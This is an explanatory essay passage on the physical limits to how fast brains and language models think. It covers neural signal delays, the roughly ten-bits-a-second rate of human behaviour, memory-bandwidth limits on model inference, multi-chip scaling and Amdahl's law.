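Groups of neurons fire in regular rhythms, which give a rough measure of a brain's pace. *The brain timewise* reports that the frequencies of these rhythms are surprisingly similar across mammals, even though brain volume varies 17,000-fold. Heart and breathing rates, by contrast, fall as animals get larger. A brain with 17,000 times the volume is about 26 times as wide, so if signal delay set the pace of thought and grew in proportion to distance, its rhythms would be about 26 times slower.

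One important rhythm, the theta rhythm of the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), does slow down in larger mammals, but by less than a factor of two. It runs at about 5 to 12 cycles a second in mice and rats and 3 to 7 in larger mammals, according to *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*.

Large brains make up for some of the extra distance with thicker nerve fibres, or axons, which carry signals faster. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and found that larger brains contain more of these fast axons. Signals in the fastest axons cross the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in 1 to 5 milliseconds. But thick axons take up a lot of room, and most axons are about as thin in a large brain as in a small one. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*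 found a few axons up to 9 micrometres wide in human brains and up to 6.5 in a macaque's.

Signals on ordinary fibres therefore take longer to cross a larger brain. Wang (2004) put crossing times at 10 to 200 milliseconds in a talk titled *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*. A synapse passes on a signal in about one millisecond, but the electrical response in the receiving cell lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. Crossing times and cell responses are similar in length, and shrinking a brain would shorten only the crossing times.

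Delay may have affected how large brains are organised. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that longer delays make it useful to keep related skills and memories close together, which could help explain why the two halves of the brain specialise. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that, across primates whose brains differ 350-fold in size, larger brains do have more tightly clustered connections and greater differences between left and right. This fits the idea of layered minds that do most of their work locally, but it doesn't prove that delay is the cause, because large brains also lack the room to keep every region equally well connected.

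Smaller nerve fibres aren't faster, and below a certain size they stop working properly. An axon carries a signal by opening channels in its membrane, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. This makes no difference in a thick axon, but in a very thin one a single open channel can set off a false signal. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports simulations in which sections of nerve cell less than 5 micrometres wide fired more than 10 times a second without any input, and sections less than 2 micrometres wide fired about 30 times a second. Axons can be thinner than that, and *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that they carry signals reliably if they are wider than 0.5 micrometres. The thinnest axons in nature are about 0.1 micrometres across, or roughly a thousand atoms.

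This limit applies to nerve cells and may not apply to other components, but it is a counterexample to de Garis's assumption that smaller parts are always faster.

### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is very slow compared with the neurons that produce it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) measures the speed of behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

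Finger speed doesn't seem to be the main limit. In one record attempt, a contestant studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Other activities in the survey range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

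The six million cone cells that detect light in one human eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits a second, which is about the rate at which a person's whole behaviour conveys information. Zheng and Meister conclude that noisy or inefficient neurons can't explain the gap. They point out that people consciously do one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. They suggest that the first brains evolved to steer a single body towards food, which required only one decision at a time.

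Several researchers have questioned what the figure measures. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the argument for conscious tasks, but he told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds but only 13 at the level of words, so the rate also depends on which level one measures.

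Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure includes only choices that change the outcome of a task. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second. The muscles and spinal cord also handle a great deal of fine control, which the figure excludes. He adds that a faster stream of inner thought might exist without ever reaching behaviour, and that nobody has measured its size.

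These replies could raise the estimate considerably, but for conscious tasks they fall far short of closing a 100-million-fold gap. Even Matt Angle, who runs a company making high-capacity brain implants, puts the ceiling at under 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Billions of fast components can therefore produce slow behaviour if most of their work never becomes a separate decision.

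If every nerve signal and every synapse took a millionth of the time, a brain would think a million times faster, as in the simulation Bostrom describes of a brain on fast hardware. But the speed-up has to reach every slow step, and adding neurons wouldn't achieve that.

Some small animals see faster than people, but it is unknown whether they also think faster, and there is currently no good reason to believe they do. Zheng and Meister asked researchers who study flies and found that none had tried to measure the information rate of a whole fly. From published data on how tethered flies turn when their surroundings rotate, they calculated a rate of 0.62 bits a second, about a hundredth of the rate of one neuron in the fly's visual system. A free fly controls more than one direction of movement, so its true rate is probably higher.

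### Why a language model waits for its memory

A language model has a simpler speed limit: how fast the processor can read the model's weights from memory. The model consists mainly of these weights, which are numbers that it learned in training and multiplies by the data passing through it. A processor chip can hold only a small part of a large model, so the rest stays in separate memory beside the chip. Each new token depends on the one before, and the processor has to read the weights again for each token.

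Take Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all the weights once takes

(140 × 10^9) / (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 0.042 seconds

or 42 milliseconds, which allows about 24 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs two operations, 140 billion in total, and the chip can perform about 10^15 a second, so it needs only 0.14 milliseconds.

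The chip does the arithmetic while the weights are arriving, so arithmetic circuits that switched a million times faster would not shorten the wait. But the chip can use each weight for many users' requests before reading the next one. By this calculation, it could serve about 300 people at once, which would raise its throughput 300-fold, though each person would wait as long as before.

Using more chips does help at first. (At least two are necessary here, because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory.) If N chips share the weights, each reads only its own share, but they must then combine their results. Llama 3 70B processes each token in 80 layers, and the chips exchange data about four times in each, or 320 times per token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that data takes about a microsecond to pass from one chip to the next and that each exchange involves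 about √N chips. His simplest formula gives

time per token = 320 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + 42 milliseconds / N

| Chips | Time spent reading weights | Time spent on exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 milliseconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 milliseconds | 5.8 milliseconds | 162 |

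The model is fastest with 26 chips, and adding more makes it slower. Actual speeds are lower than the formula predicts because it ignores several fixed delays. In 2024 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 150 tokens a second from the fastest service running this model on Nvidia chips. Operators often accept much lower speeds to serve more people. In SemiAnalysis's test of Kimi K2.5, for example, each user received about 29 tokens a second.

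Distance causes very little of this delay. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, while neighbouring chips in a server are usually less than a metre apart. The circuits and software that send and receive the data take up nearly all of the microsecond, so moving the same chips closer together would hardly shorten the delay.

### What smaller transistors did for language models

Erdil also calculates how fast the same model could run on three generations of Nvidia chips, this time with one byte per weight and more realistic delays. The V100, from 2017, could reach 105 tokens a second, the A100 132 and the H100 152. The H100 has nearly four times as many transistors as the V100 on a chip of about the same size, yet its top speed for this model is only 45 per cent higher. The number of chips needed to reach top speed improved more, falling from 102 to 24.

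Faster memory also brings a less than proportional gain in speed. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by at most 20 per cent for short texts, because the exchanges take as long as before. Groq, which designs chips for running language models, keeps the weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory can supply up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's rate, but in Artificial Analysis's 2024 tests, Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the best one using Nvidia chips. Each Groq chip holds about 230 megabytes, so even with one byte per weight, Llama 3 70B needs more than 300 of them.

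Denser memory would help more, because a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer exchanges between them. Some designers go further and make one processor from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that factories normally cut into separate chips. Others build a model's weights permanently into the circuits, so the processor doesn't have to fetch them from memory.

An idealised example gives an idea of the possible gain. At the density of TSMC's newest on-chip memory, Llama 3 70B's 140 gigabytes would fill a square of silicon 17 centimetres wide, small enough to cut from a single wafer. At the signal speed that *CLIP-3D* gives for an older chip, a signal would cross the square in about 9 nanoseconds. Each of the 320 stages involves multiplying and then adding up thousands of numbers. If the machine adds 8,192 numbers in pairs, that takes 13 rounds, so at two billion rounds a second, the multiplication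 and additions take about 7 nanoseconds. With one crossing per stage, a token would take

320 × (9 + 7) nanoseconds ≈ 5 microseconds

or about 200,000 tokens a second. A real machine would be much slower, since it would need room for its arithmetic circuits and time for other steps. But distance and switching would finally account for most of the delay. Smaller components would then make the model faster, as de Garis and Wilczek expect, provided that they also switched faster and their wires didn't slow down.

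### Doing dependent steps together

Engineers can also shorten a model's chain of dependent steps without changing the hardware. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The method preserves the large model's output probabilities, so the text is no worse. If each predicted token has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, four predictions yield about three usable tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. Erdil finds that this can roughly double the speed, after accounting for the time the small model takes.

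In a related method, the model itself predicts several future tokens at once. *Sequential Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this made the large language model DeepSeek-V3 up to three times faster. Both methods use spare throughput to increase serial speed and depend on language being predictable. Hard steps in an argument are less predictable, so these methods probably speed them up less.

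Training a model involves a chain of dependent steps too. The computer adjusts the weights after each batch of examples and needs the new weights to process the next batch. Within each batch, the data must pass through the layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could be with the technology of the time. Above about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the largest run up to then, chips would spend more and more time waiting for data. Above about 10^31, no number of chips could finish the run in three months, because the delays in its chain of steps would take longer than that.

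The two researchers estimate that better connections might allow runs up to a hundred times larger. To go further, designers would have to use larger batches, so that the weights need fewer updates, or models with fewer, wider layers. The researchers warn that both changes may be difficult.

### Waiting for the outside world

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task has a limited effect if the rest takes as long as before. Let w be the share of the original time that can't be shortened, and let everything else become s times faster. Then

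overall gain = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However large s becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/w. This is Amdahl's law.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, nine for thinking and one for an experiment. If thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine days shrink to less than a second, but the experiment still takes a day, so the project as a whole goes about ten times faster.

| Share of the time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
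|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

The 1 + S limit on a shrinking machine is a case of the same law, because shrinking leaves the switching time unchanged.

A fast mind can be kept waiting by other people as easily as by an experiment. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a study of how people work with AI agents, estimates that a person can give instructions at no more than about 20 bits a second, roughly the rate of speech. An agent can present its results much faster, for example in a diagram, but that doesn't shorten its wait for instructions. At 160 words a minute, a hundred-word request takes about 38 seconds, which would seem like 14 months to a mind running a million times faster than a person.

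Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, but a fast mind could change the task. It might run several experiments at once or replace some of them with calculations. If it shortened the day-long experiment to a tenth of a day, the ten-day project would take about two and a half hours. It could also concentrate on subjects such as mathematics that need few experiments. The law therefore gives a good estimate of how much extra speed would help with a particular job, but a poor estimate of the most a fast mind could achieve.

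### Thinking faster, thinking more and thinking better

Thinking faster means having a higher serial speed. Smaller parts raise serial speed if signal delay limits it, or if switching time limits it and the smaller parts also switch faster. In present AI systems, memory and the equipment that links chips cause most of the delay, so smaller parts help most by letting more of a model fit onto one chip.

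Smaller parts directly raise throughput, the amount of thinking a machine can do at once, as long as it can power and cool them. People seem unable to think several conscious thoughts at once, however many neurons they have. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between brain and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that the reason they can't is "a deep mystery".

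Thinking better means reaching conclusions that the original mind would have missed. Extra speed can help, since a model that writes tokens ten times faster can do ten times as much reasoning before a deadline. Extra throughput can also help if the model tries many answers and has a reliable way to recognise a good one. But a mind that lacks the necessary knowledge or can't spot its own mistakes may only reach the wrong answer sooner.

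Larger models trained on more data generally give better answers, and smaller parts make room for more weights, but the extra weights slow the model down. Erdil cites tests of three sizes of Google's PaLM model, whose fastest times were 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. The largest has about 67 times as many weights as the smallest and takes eight times as long per token, so the time grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights.

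A designer who halves the width of every memory cell and stacks the cells in three dimensions can store eight times as many weights in the same space. If memory and the links between chips stay as fast as before, the square-root rule implies that a model filling that space would think about 2.8 times more slowly.
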